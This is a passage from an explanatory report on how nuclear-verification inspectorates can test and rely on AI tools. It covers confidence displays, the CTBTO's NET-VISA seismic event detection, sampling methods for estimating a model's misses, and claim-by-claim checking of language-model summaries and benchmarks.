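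A questionnaire is still useful. Participants tended to underestimate VAL's reliability, and inspectors who underestimate a real tool may stop using it, so a display that raises trust can be worthwhile if it brings their estimates closer to the tool's actual reliability. That comparison has to use the right figure, which depends on what counts as an error. Someone who counted wrong seal numbers as errors would have been correct to put VAL's reliability at 69 per cent instead of 80.

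Trust and performance have diverged in other experiments too. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues had 130 online participants watch a model label animal pictures as cats or dogs. Each round showed 15 pictures for 18 seconds. A green border meant the model's confidence was at least 80 per cent, and a yellow border meant it was lower. One group saw the model make mistakes on cats and dogs, while the other saw it make mistakes on squirrels and other small mammals that it had not learned to classify. In both groups, the model made five mistakes per round, all marked with yellow borders.

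Although people who saw the unfamiliar animals rated the model's workings as easier to understand and decided faster, they corrected fewer of its mistakes than the other group did. This was surprising, because anyone who had noticed the pattern needed only to correct the yellow pictures. The two groups did not differ in how they rated the model's performance or how willing they were to rely on it.

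Earlier work by the same research group is more favourable to confidence displays. *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, by Meyers, Murry and colleagues, summarises experiments in which people did better, decided faster, rated the model's performance higher and were more willing to rely on it when its stated confidence matched its accuracy. But the comparison group's model displayed high confidence whether it was right or wrong. The experiments therefore show that accurate confidence displays are better than misleading ones, whereas the VAL experiment compared displaying confidence with displaying none.

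Meyers and colleagues also analysed what 130 participants wrote about the two kinds of model. Comments that the model was accurate when confident were more than four times as common among people whose model had honest confidence. One of them estimated that the green pictures were right about 95 per cent of the time and the yellow ones wrong about 95 per cent of the time. With 15 seconds to review 15 pictures, it makes sense to look mainly at the yellow ones. The danger in verification is that a confident mistake then gets even less attention than it would without the borders.

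For rare events, correct probabilities would turn almost every border yellow. Two colours could still separate stronger flags from weaker ones, but the threshold would have to be based on the model's past performance in that kind of case.

### Which choices the evidence supports

When there is a screen, the best-supported choice is to mark the object on the picture. Marking made people faster and more accurate in a controlled comparison, and an inspector can check the mark by looking. A spoken location is a weaker substitute because it resembles the sentence beside the image, which helped less in Gastelum's experiment. It is still worth giving for seals because it tells the inspector where to start looking, but increasing the inspector's trust is not a sufficient reason to include it.

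The tool should also show when its confidence is low, in words or rounded figures. Decimals suggest a precision that few models have, and the evidence doesn't favour them. The inspectorate should first check the figures at the base rate its staff will meet, then try the same notice on reports that nothing is wrong, where the more serious errors occur.

For seals, the assistant should have the inspector confirm the seal number before it reports on tampering. Coram and colleagues recommend protecting secondary tasks of this kind from the main one, and a separate step is a simple way to do that. Nobody has shown that it works, but it takes a few seconds and addresses a failure that occurred in both experiments.

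Suggested repeats are a sensible default for both tasks. Requiring a repeat makes more sense when the reading will enter the record or start a dispute with an operator, provided the second reading is independent and the rule for combining the two is already in place. The case for showing history is much weaker, because VAL's experiments found no large effect on trust and had yet to establish its effect on decisions. An inspectorate that wants to show history could do so after the inspector has recorded a first judgement, so that an old value can prompt the inspector to look again but can't influence that judgement.

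All of this evidence comes from people working at their own computers. Participants in VAL's location and confidence experiments lived in the United States and spoke fluent English, so they did not face the noise, jet lag and foreign language that make a voice assistant attractive to inspectors. *The Impacts of Explainability and Confidence on User Trust*, an article from the same project in the *ESARDA Bulletin*, a European safeguards journal, is part of this simulated work. An inspectorate can compare displays in the tests it runs on its own staff and choose the one that helps them catch the most errors, even if they prefer another.

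## Finding what the model missed

Finding what a model missed usually means searching the material it did not flag, and nuclear-test monitoring has a long record of such searches. At the International Data Centre in Vienna, part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), analysts review a computer's list of events every day, and the centre keeps both that list and the analysts' bulletin. *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, a 2025 conference poster by Ali and Alamneh, counts 1,019,870 events in the analysts' bulletin from 2000 to the end of 2024.

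### From station signals to a reviewed bulletin

Stations send their recordings to Vienna continuously. For seismic stations, software divides the signal's average strength over a short window by its average over a longer one, and registers a detection when the ratio passes a threshold. It records the time, strength and direction of each arrival.

A second program, Global Association, then works out which detections came from the same event. The centre has run it since 2001. It divides the Earth into grid cells and, for each cell, groups the detections that fit waves from an event there. It issues three event lists, at one, four and six hours after real time. The centre also uses the first two lists to choose which auxiliary stations to ask for extra recordings.

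Analysts start from the third list. They correct arrival times, add signals the software missed and reject events it built from unrelated signals. Sometimes the software has split one earthquake into several events or merged two into one, and the analysts have to work out which signals belong to which event. Then they *scan*, or look for real events missing from the list. Every event they save enters the Late Event Bulletin. Those with enough evidence, including detections at three or more primary stations, also enter the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which goes to governments. About a fifth of the saved events don't meet that standard.

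Analysts spend much of their time on events that never happened. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 42 per cent of the 587,407 events in ten years of the first automatic list matched an event in the analysts' bulletin. One reason is that Global Association uses only the stations that detected something. It can combine unrelated signals from three distant stations into an event even when a nearer station that should have recorded the event detected nothing, which an analyst would notice.

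Cohen and colleagues built classifiers that use this silence as evidence and tested them on a year of data. When set to keep 95 per cent of the real events, a simple classifier removed only 30 per cent of the false ones. Adding measures of how well the detections and silences fitted the physics raised this to 59 per cent, and a more complex model reached 72 per cent.

The team suggests using such a classifier as a screen to reduce the analysts' workload. But a screen that deletes events has the discarding role, and so risks losing real ones. If 42 per cent of the test year's 61,658 automatic events were real, a screen that kept 95 per cent of the real events would still lose about 1,300 of them, or three to four a day. Analysts could instead use the score to order the list, which would save less time but lose no events.

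### How NET-VISA works

NET-VISA, short for Network Processing Vertically Integrated Seismic Analysis, grew out of a 2009 workshop at which the CTBTO sought help from machine learning researchers. It starts from the same detections as Global Association but looks for the set of events that best explains all of them together, including the silences. By Bayes' rule,

P(events | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections | events).

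The first factor on the right is the probability of events of those sizes in those places. It comes from ten years of earthquakes, plus a small probability everywhere, since someone could set off an explosion where earthquakes never occur. The second factor describes what the stations should record if the events are real. It covers travel times, the usual errors in measuring them, each station's chance of detecting an event of a given size and distance, and how often each station produces false detections. The program learns most of these quantities from the analysts' bulletin.

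There are too many possible sets of events to try, so the program improves its answer in steps. It proposes an event to explain a detection, reassigns detections between events, and tries random changes to each event's place, time and magnitude. It deletes any event that explains its detections no better than noise would, then repeats these steps.

Here is an invented example of how the evidence adds up. Four stations record signals that fit a possible event. At each of them, a real event would produce such a signal 60 per cent of the time and noise would do so 3 per cent of the time, so each detection multiplies the odds that the event is real by 20. Three other stations had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the event but recorded nothing, and each silence multiplies the odds by about 0.1. If the odds of such an event at that place and time were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, they are now

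1/1,000 × 20⁴ × 0.1³ = 0.16.

The event is more likely false than real, so the program deletes it. With only one silent station, the odds would be 16 to 1 that the event was real, and the program would keep it.

Because NET-VISA uses past earthquakes, people asked whether it would discount an explosion in a quiet region. CTBTO staff answered with the example of North Korea's third nuclear test, in 2013. The program gave the test a score of 821.5, to which its location contributed only −12.7. This is reassuring about strong events, but less so about weak ones. Location scores that year ranged from −4.4 to −23.8. These scores are logarithms, and if they are natural logarithms, location favoured the highest-scoring event over the lowest by more than 200 million to one. In the invented example, an event would need six or seven more detections to make up that difference, and a small test in an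 unexpected place might not have them.

### A second scanner beside the old program

The developers reported early on that NET-VISA missed about 60 per cent fewer events than Global Association. Before giving it to all the analysts, the centre had two of them test it in two trials. In the first, they reviewed 116 events that NET-VISA had proposed over three days of data but that were not in the finished bulletin. They confirmed 42, though only six met the standard for the Reviewed Event Bulletin. For the second, the centre took five days of data and removed the events that analysts had originally found by scanning. NET-VISA proposed 177 additional events. The analysts confirmed 75, and 33 of those met the standard.

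The analysts rejected 64 per cent of the suggestions in the first trial and 58 per cent in the second. These rates make NET-VISA look worse than it is, because the trials left out the easy events already on the other list.

All the analysts began using NET-VISA in January 2018. They still reviewed Global Association's list first, then pressed a button to see the events that only NET-VISA had proposed. Le Bras (2019), in *machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood*, wrote that NET-VISA would replace Global Association "if sufficient confidence is established". The centre had reason to be careful, because several teams depended on the automatic list and Global Association had detected every announced North Korean test since the first in 2006. As a second scanner, NET-VISA could only add events, so analysts would still see any event that Global Association found and NET-VISA missed.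 This arrangement made extra work for the analysts, who sometimes built by hand an event that NET-VISA had already found but they had not yet seen.

The next table compares the two programs' complete lists with the Reviewed Event Bulletin from July 2018 to July 2019.

| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Bulletin events that the program found | 69.75% | 86.36% |
| Bulletin events that it missed | 30.25% | 13.64% |
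| Events on its list that were not in the bulletin | 55.90% | 52.54% |

NET-VISA missed 55 per cent fewer events, close to the early claim of 60 per cent. The last row overstates the number of false events for both programs because it includes real events that were too weak for the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

The effect on the analysts' own bulletin was much smaller. *Interactive analysis prospective on implementation of the NET-VISA* (Qorbani, Ali and colleagues, 2022) compared the 1,200 days after NET-VISA's introduction with two earlier periods of the same length. The Late Event Bulletin grew by 4.6 per cent, or about seven events a day, and the number of events that analysts found by scanning rose by 17.9 per cent. The bulletin grew so little because analysts had already been finding many of the events that Global Association missed. A manager who hears that a new model misses 60 per cent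 fewer events should therefore ask how many of those events the staff would have caught anyway.

The 4.6 per cent is also uncertain because the number of earthquakes varies. The bulletin held 42,782 events in 2013 but averaged about 48,800 a year from 2018 to 2021, a difference three times as large as the effect. Qorbani and colleagues used the earlier periods to check for such influences and concluded that NET-VISA was responsible for the effect. The automatic list shrank slightly while scanning found more events, which supports their conclusion, but a before-and-after comparison can't exclude every other cause.

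Averages also hide regional differences. In one stretch of the Eastern Mediterranean, NET-VISA listed more than twice as many events as Global Association, compared with 16 per cent more worldwide, most likely because it made much more use of an auxiliary station on Crete. An analyst could learn little about either program's performance in that area from a single worldwide miss rate.

By 2025 the analysts were using several scanning methods. One tool shows when waves from a possible event should reach each station, so that analysts know when to look for signals. They also have the NET-VISA button, and they search recordings by eye, especially after large earthquakes. Ali and Alamneh estimate that scanning contributes about 17 per cent of the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, puts the share that began on the automatic list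 at about 60 per cent, so scanning would explain less than half of the remainder. The others may be events that analysts rebuilt so thoroughly that nobody could trace them to the automatic list.

Most events found by scanning are below magnitude 4 and are based on fewer than eight signal measurements. North Korea's first test measured 4.1, and an explosion in a large underground cavity can look much smaller than it is. Software therefore most often misses events in the magnitude range where a state would try to hide a test.

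### The decision to change the starting point

*Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, 2023) recommended swapping the two programs so that analysts would start from NET-VISA's list. *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) described tests of a version that runs the full sequence of lists. These tests matter because NET-VISA had until then worked with auxiliary recordings that the centre requested based on Global Association's events.

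Member states' verification experts, who meet as Working Group B, accepted the swap in 2025. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls the decision a major advance, but presents it as an approval, not a completed change. The approved version also learns differently. The 2018 version updated its station statistics every week from the last 60 days of the bulletin. The centre had chosen 60 days after trying several periods and weighting a missed event ten times as heavily as a false one. The new version uses long-term statistics, drawn from roughly five to ten years of data according to *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025). That should make the lists more consistent from month to month, but the program may be slower to adjust when a station becomes noisier or gets new equipment.

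The effect of the swap will be hard to measure, because the centre is also replacing the software analysts use for review. Arnal, Zachar and colleagues expect that work to continue until 2028, in *Progress on the modernization of the IDC seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data*. If both changes happen at about the same time, it will be unclear which one caused a rise or fall in the number of events.

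### Judging a tool by a bulletin it helped to make

Nearly all the figures for NET-VISA come from comparing it with the analysts' bulletin. This is a fair test of false events, since the analysts reject more than half of what both programs propose. But it is a weaker test of misses, because the bulletin leaves out any event that both the software and the analysts missed.

The swap will make this worse. Suppose that 1,000 real events occur, NET-VISA finds 860, Global Association finds 60 of the others, and analysts find half of the events missing from the lists they see. With both lists, analysts find 40 of the remaining 80, so the bulletin contains 960 events and NET-VISA appears to have found 90 per cent of them. With only NET-VISA's list, analysts find 70 of the remaining 140, so the bulletin contains 930 events and NET-VISA appears to have found 92 per cent, because 30 more real events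 are missing from the bulletin.

NET-VISA also learns from the bulletin. If it tends to miss a certain kind of event and analysts rarely add such events by hand, the next set of statistics will make them look rarer or harder to detect than they are. Using years of data slows this but does not prevent it.

The centre can limit the problem by continuing to run Global Association in the background and showing analysts its extra events on randomly chosen days. It can also check the model against events known from other sources. CTBTO staff did this with data from 2013, using events that denser networks had located to within five kilometres. NET-VISA found more of these events than Global Association did, and more than the analysts' bulletin contained. This is better evidence than any comparison with the bulletin, although dense networks are seldom in the remote places where outside monitoring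 matters most.

### A first look without the model

For other kinds of data, the simplest check is to have an inspector review some of the material before seeing the model's flags. The software should choose the material at random and store the inspector's answers before it shows the flags. If the inspector finds 40 cask movements and the model flagged 36 of them, the model misses about 10 per cent of the movements that a person can find. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 3 to 24 per cent.

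An inspector who searches before seeing any flags also avoids the tendency, seen in the letter-search experiments, to overlook what the model left unmarked. The method can't reveal what people and the model both miss, such as a cask hidden by steam.

### A second model with different weaknesses

A second model costs less time than a second inspector, and comparing the two models gives an estimate of what both missed. If one finds *a* items, the other finds *b*, and *m* items appear on both lists, the estimated total is

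N ≈ a × b / m.

Suppose one detector finds 90 real cask movements, another finds 80, and 76 of the movements appear in both sets. The estimated total is about 95. Together the detectors find 94, so they miss about one movement.

The formula works only if the two models miss movements independently. If another 25 movements took place in thick steam and neither model could detect them, the formula would still give 95, although the true total would be about 120. Shared weaknesses always lower the estimate, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum.

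NET-VISA and Global Association share an important weakness. Both start from the same list of detections, so neither can use a signal that the station software failed to detect. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) describes SIGVISA, a research system that works directly from the recorded signals. It found many additional weak events at the same rate of false events, and cut the average location error by three quarters.

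Kitov uses another method that works from the recordings. The software takes the signals of a past event as a template and searches for similar ones, which can reveal events about ten times weaker than ordinary processing finds. In earlier trials, experienced analysts who reviewed the resulting lists added 50 to 70 per cent more events that met the centre's standard. But each template matches only events close to the original one, within a few kilometres for the closer stations. Because the templates come from the centre's own bulletin, the method is weakest in places where the bulletin has no past events.

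The method has since been used in a real dispute. The US under secretary Thomas DiNanno claimed that a secret nuclear test took place at Lop Nor, the Chinese test site, on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO reported no event consistent with a nuclear explosion that day. Kitov reprocessed three days of data for the region with 76 templates and found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, compared with one in the bulletin. In Kitov's judgement, the bulletin event was too strong to be mistaken for a test, and the timing of the others suggested that most came from mining and other industry. No analyst had confirmed them. The search found no evidence of a test but did not rule one out, because an explosion of about a kiloton in a cavity 20 metres in radius could be too weak to detect.

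When a search finds nothing, analysts can still work out how large an event could have gone undetected. Threshold monitoring does this by using the noise at each station to calculate the detection limit for a given place and time. The centre's old version showed hourly averages. According to Arnal and colleagues, a new version that went into internal use in January 2025 shows values every ten seconds. The difference could matter after a large earthquake, when strong waves may hide a small explosion for a few minutes without much affecting the hourly average.

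A second model also needs its own test in the region where analysts will use it. Sabah's *Yapay zeka, diğer yöntemlerin kaçırdığı deprem sinyallerini tespit edebiliyor* (2026) reports on a network trained on 30 years of data from NORSAR, a Norwegian research organisation. The network detected weak signals more reliably than traditional methods, but did less well outside the region its training data came from.

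### Inserted test items

The staff tests that mix archived cask pictures into ordinary review can also measure the model and the analyst together, if the pictures pass through the model first and testers count how many are detected by the end of the process. A seismic test could take the recording of a past explosion, reduce it to a tenth of its amplitude (a drop of one unit of magnitude), and add it to ordinary noise from the same stations. Testers could repeat this at several amplitudes to find the magnitude at which the process begins to fail. They would have to use a copy of the station data, because the CTBTO passes its data on to governments.

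The results can give a rough estimate of how many real items inspectors missed. If inspectors found 45 of 50 inserted casks, they probably found about 90 per cent of the real movements too. If they found 18 real movements, there were probably about 20 in total, so they missed about two.

The estimate is too optimistic if the inserted items are easier to find than real ones. Inspectors may recognise pictures they have seen before. A reduced recording of a large explosion isn't quite the same as a recording of a small one, which tends to contain higher frequencies. Above all, testers can only insert the kinds of event they have thought of, so some items should come from the separate team that devises disguises.

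### Sampling what the model left unflagged

Inserted items show how often the process fails on known cases. To find out whether it has failed on the real data, someone has to look at unflagged material. Suppose the model left N pictures unflagged and d of them contain something it missed. An inspector reviews n pictures chosen at random. Each missed item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all of them stay out is about

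β = (1 − n/N)^d.

Solving for n gives the number of pictures to review:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)).

In the camera example, the detector flagged about 2,000 of 100,000 pictures and left about 98,000. Suppose it missed ten items, and the inspectorate wants a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them. Then β is 0.05, and

n = 98,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) = 98,000 × 0.259 ≈ 25,400.

The inspector has to review more than a quarter of the pictures that the model was supposed to screen out. The number to review rises steeply as misses become rarer.

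| Missed items among 98,000 pictures | Pictures to review | Hours at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,900 | 4 |
| 10 | 25,400 | 35 |
| 5 | 44,200 | 61 |
| 2 | 76,100 | 106 |
| 1 | 93,100 | 129 |

The detector in that example missed only one of its 20 real cases, so the last row applies. To have a 95 per cent chance of drawing a single missed picture, an inspector must review 95 per cent of the pictures the model did not flag, so the model saves almost no work. If the inspector reviews only 2,900 of them and finds nothing, the inspectorate can conclude that there are probably fewer than 100 misses, which is not enough assurance when even one would be serious.

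The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every missed item in the sample. If inspectors spot only 74 per cent of them, as people did in the unaided letter search, the sample needed for ten missed items grows to about 34,300 pictures. If there is only one missed item, even reviewing all 98,000 pictures would give only a 74 per cent chance of finding it.

Inspectors can do much better if they know how long an event lasts. The cask that stood above the pond for six hours appeared in 36 pictures, so an inspector who looks at every 36th picture, about 2,700 in all, is certain to see any cask that stays that long. But a cask moved through the scene in an hour would have only about a one in six chance of appearing in the sample. Inspectors should therefore base the interval on the shortest time in which the plant's cranes and vehicles could move a cask through the scene. They should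 also choose the starting point at random, so that the operator can't plan around it.

Scores can also help direct the search. If eight of the ten missed items are among the 10,000 unflagged pictures with the highest scores, a random sample of about 3,100 from that group has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The inspectorate should still spend part of its time on the low-scoring pictures, because an item disguised well enough to fool the model completely would be among them.

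For seismic data, the equivalent would be to pick hours and regions at random and have an analyst search the recordings from scratch. When NET-VISA came into use, the centre's analysts did not do this systematically. They searched by hand when an unexplained signal caught their attention. Analysts can find real events this way, but they can't tell how many remain undetected, because they didn't choose the data at random.

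None of these methods reliably finds a single well-hidden event, so analysts still need seals or fuel counts to back up a model that discards pictures. In test monitoring, radioactive xenon can provide that backup, since it may reach a station even when no one noticed the explosion's seismic signal.

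## Relying on language models for documents and open sources

Sampling works for camera pictures because the software sorts each one into a flagged or an unflagged pile. A language model, which is trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, produces paragraphs. If one of the ten claims in a paragraph is wrong, a single score for the paragraph can't show which one. The wrong claim, such as a false date, also reads as fluently as the rest. And when a summary leaves facts out, the model doesn't put them in a separate pile that analysts can sample.

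The IAEA's 2025 workshop called invented answers, or hallucinations, "currently an inevitable feature of generative AI", because the models work by probability. It advised staff to look for ways to detect misleading outputs and limit their harm.

### Which outputs are cheap to check

According to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, the agency uses machine learning on open sources to help check whether states' declarations are complete. Language models could do several parts of that work, some of which are much easier to check than others.

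| Task | Checking what the model wrote | Finding what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting news and papers by relevance | Read the items it kept | Read a sample of the rejected items |
| Translating | Ask a speaker of the language to compare key sentences | Go through the original paragraph by paragraph |
| Summarising | Compare each claim with its source | Read the sources |
| Answering a technical question | Redo the calculation or consult a handbook | Ask an expert which conditions the answer ignores |
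| Comparing a declaration with other records | Look up each reported mismatch | Compare the records again |

The checks in the middle column mostly take minutes. Those in the right column can take as long as doing the task without a model, except for sorting, because an analyst can still count and sample the rejected items. Translation is quick to check only if someone in the office reads the language, so an office that bought the tool because nobody does will struggle to judge it. For comparisons, it is safer to have the model copy the figures into a table and an ordinary program compare them, so that the analyst has to check only the copying.

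Reference data can make model outputs easier to check, as it does for place names. *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models* describes how a team at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States used language models to identify locations from open-source text. Ambiguous names, vague descriptions and misinformation all made this difficult. The team concluded that the models could speed up the work but that their outputs needed systematic checks against authoritative geographic data. Such a check can confirm that a town exists, but if two towns share the name, a person still has to work out which one the article refers to.

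### Answers tied to sources

The workshop favoured *retrieval-augmented generation*, which makes a model answer from chosen documents:

1. Software cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It converts the question in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest.
3. It gives those passages to the model, with an instruction to answer from them and cite them.
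4. The analyst opens the cited passages and compares them with the answer.

Further training on the agency's own documents, the alternative to retrieval, takes more computing and needs regular updates, and the resulting answers don't come with references. With retrieval, the search may still miss the passage that matters, and the model may misread what it receives or fill a gap from its training data.

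Ndum, Tao and colleagues tested a retrieval system for nuclear safety, security and safeguards in *RADIANT-LLM* (2026). They asked it 12 questions about a Los Alamos report on designing a store for used fuel, split each answer into single claims and scored each claim against reference answers from experts.

| System | Correctness score | Rate of unsupported claims | Score for citing the right page or figure |
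|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from 250 documents | 0.88 | 8% | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT with web search | 0.78 | 6% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 through a university service, no web | 0.47 | 40% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 with no added context | 0.47 | 49% | 0 |

The last two systems had no access to the report, so their results mainly show what happens when a model answers from memory about a document it can't consult. The difference between 8 and 6 per cent is not meaningful, since one wholly unsupported answer in 12 would produce a rate of 8 per cent. The citation scores are more useful. ChatGPT made few unsupported claims, but none of its citations led to the right page, so an analyst would have struggled to confirm even its correct answers. GPT-5.2 without context cited genuine American and IAEA regulations but got the design wrong, naming surveillance cameras as the system that served both security and safeguards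 when the report specified exit and entry control.

Errors can also enter before anyone asks a question, when software turns diagrams into searchable text. In a separate test on three textbook pages, GPT-4o, an older model, had an unsupported-claim rate of 48 per cent when it used its own descriptions of the diagrams and 10 per cent when it used a stronger model's. The analyst should therefore check claims against the original page rather than the extracted text, because a claim can match the extracted text and still misrepresent the diagram.

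### Checking a summary claim by claim

In this invented example, an analyst asks a model to summarise three documents about a fuel fabrication plant: the operator's declaration, a report on a March inspection, and a newspaper article. The summary makes six claims.

| Claim | Citation | What the documents contain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant opened in 2019 | Declaration, p. 2 | Opening in 2019 | Supported |
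| It has two process halls | Declaration, p. 3 | Floor plan with two halls | Supported |
| It can process 300 tonnes of uranium a year | Declaration, p. 4 | 200 tonnes now, 300 after an expansion planned for 2028 | Wrong |
| Inspectors found no discrepancy in March | Inspection report, p. 1 | No discrepancy in the items checked | Supported |
| The plant took on 40 workers this summer | Newspaper article | 40 new workers since June | Supported |
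| It exports fuel to two neighbouring states | None | Nothing about exports in any document | Unsupported |

The export claim is the easiest to catch because it has no citation. The capacity claim is more dangerous. The figure 300 does appear on page 4, so software that only checks for the number there would pass the claim. An analyst who accepted it would see nothing odd in deliveries of 250 tonnes of uranium a year, more than the plant could process.

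The summary also omits that the inspectors couldn't enter one storeroom because of building work, which they record on page 9 of the inspection report. Checking these six claims might never reveal that omission. The fourth claim is accurate and its citation is sound, but a reader will probably take it to cover the whole plant. If the model corrected the capacity and dropped the exports, every remaining claim would be supported, but the summary would still not mention the storeroom.

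To reduce such omissions, the analyst can write a list of standard questions before seeing any summary and ask the model each one separately. Examples are whether inspectors were refused access anywhere and whether they left any items unmeasured. This helps only with omissions that someone has foreseen. To find others, a person has to read a random sample of the source documents in full and compare them with their summaries.

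A second model can take over part of the claim checking. Suppose 5 of 100 claims are unsupported, and the checker flags 90 per cent of those along with 5 per cent of the supported ones. The analyst then reads about nine passages instead of 100 and misses, on average, one unsupported claim for every 200 claims. The analyst will miss more if the two models share weaknesses.

### Repeated questions, refusals and smaller models

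Asking the same question several times can expose answers that the model is making up. The software collects, say, ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing and reports the size of the largest group. If the model gives the plant's capacity as 200, 300, 450 and 600 tonnes in different answers, the analyst knows to check the document before using any of them. But if the model misreads page 4 in the same way every time, all ten answers will be 300 and the wrong figure will look reliable.

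Ndum and colleagues found that their system, with 100 documents to search, had an unsupported-claim rate of 47 per cent in one run and zero in another with identical settings. In the bad run, it gave a requirement for detecting plutonium but omitted the accompanying limit on false alarms. They attribute the inconsistency to the randomness of the model's output. A buyer who had seen only the other run would have thought the system faultless, so a test should repeat every question.

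A system can also return no answer. The workshop listed "Knowing When You Don't Know" as a general problem for search systems and language models. The Texas A&M system sometimes returned a message that the answer was not in its documents, which kept its rate of unsupported claims down. Verification analysts need to handle such messages carefully, because the search may have missed the passage, and "no exports found" can become "no exports" by the time it reaches a State evaluation group. Testers should ask some questions whose answers are in the documents and some whose answers are not, and count the errors for each kind separately.

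The workshop also recommended looking at *knowledge graphs*, which store facts as links between named things, such as "company A supplied pump B to plant C". Participants thought these graphs could reduce factual errors in retrieval systems and let small models do more. *From Data to Evidence*, by Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara, proposes a graph-based design for reactor licensing documents in which the chain of evidence, not the model, is the authoritative source. Verification needs the same rule. But if a language model builds the graph, each misreading becomes a link that looks like an established fact, so every link should cite its source document.

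The workshop suggested using traditional, smaller and more transparent models to sort text. NukeLM, which classifies nuclear papers, is roughly this kind of model, and an inspectorate can test it like any other detector. A large language model may sort more accurately, particularly in languages for which the agency has few labelled examples. The agency can compare the two fairly by measuring their miss rates on the same set of reports. If the rates are close, the smaller model is the better choice because it is easier to test and to run without an outside connection.

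### Tests on nuclear questions

*NuclearQA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023), the first benchmark for language models made by nuclear experts, is now mainly of historical interest. It consists of 100 questions written at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. An expert graded the answers of four small models from 1 (nonsense) to 5 (correct). Llama 2 had the most fully correct answers, 27, but produced nonsense 32 times. Flan-T5 got only 13 right but had the highest average grade, because half its answers were wrong but related to the question. The grading scale therefore rewarded the errors an analyst is least likely to notice.

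Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026), in *NuclearQAv2*, tested nine models at Los Alamos on 1,239 questions. The table shows three of the best.

| | Yes or no (750) | Numerical (206) | Short answer (283) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 80% | 79% | 78% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 72% | 81% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 67% | 82% | 78% |

The gain since 2023 is large, although the two sets of questions differ too much for a direct comparison. The score of 80 per cent on yes-or-no questions overstates what the models know, since someone who knew 60 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would, on average, score the same. But the test put the models at a disadvantage by requiring answers without any working, and stronger models have come out since.

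Some of the errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. One sample question is how much natural uranium it takes to make enriched fuel containing 1 kilogram of uranium-235, and the expected answer is 200 kilograms. The answer actually depends on how enriched the fuel is and how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste, neither of which is specified. For fuel enriched to 3 per cent, it is about 183 kilograms if the waste contains 0.2 per cent uranium-235 and about 279 if it contains 0.4 per cent. The graders accept anything within 15 per cent of 200, so they would pass the first answer and fail the second, though both are sound. That margin is also far too wide for nuclear accounting, since 15 per cent of Iran's 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium would be 66 kilograms.

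All the questions came from one textbook. An older language model wrote the short-answer questions and some of the yes-or-no ones, and a language model also graded the short answers. A score of 79 per cent is therefore a reason not to use these models as a handbook, but it is weak evidence of how well they would summarise an inspection report they were given. To find that out, an inspectorate has to test them with questions on its own documents.

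Questions of judgement are harder still to test, because there may be no agreed answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave models 151 nuclear policy scenarios, including 25 on arms control and 25 on non-proliferation. Their choices varied by model and policy area. In escalation scenarios, how often some models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use also depended on how the question was framed. An analyst who asks a model whether a state's explanation is credible may get an answer that depends on which model the office uses, which is another reason to confine these tools to finding and arranging evidence.

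### How people rely on generated text

Source checking protects an inspectorate only if people do it, and experiments suggest that most don't. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. People agreed with 78 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw the answer alone, and with 68 per cent when it included links to sources. They agreed with 83 per cent when the answer included an explanation, and with 77 per cent when it included both an explanation and links, so adding the explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the links.

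Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link. When people opened one, they were right on 37 per cent of the questions the model had got wrong, compared with 24 per cent when they didn't, but they took about twice as long. Most people had got these questions wrong in a pilot, so the error rates are higher than they would be among specialists. The reluctance to click is more likely than the error rates to carry over to specialists. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked on references less than a quarter of the time with every chatbot tested, and were still satisfied with the answers.

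Citations can raise trust even when nobody reads them. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot and found that citations made them trust its answers more without making them feel a need to check. Those who did check often went to the same sources the chatbot had used, which would not expose errors in those sources. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that naming sources raised trust most on factual and technical questions, the kind that verification analysts ask. In a survey of researchers reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 31 of 75 AI users often came across invented citations, yet 13 of the 75 cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.

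People judge claims better when the evidence is easy to read. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that open a small window showing the steps and results behind a claim about data. With these citations, people saw correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate than with no explanation.

The most useful experiment for document work compared three ways of checking. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge facts that a model had supposedly extracted from articles. Of these facts, 30 per cent were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had a language model's explanation. The last row is calculated from the published averages.

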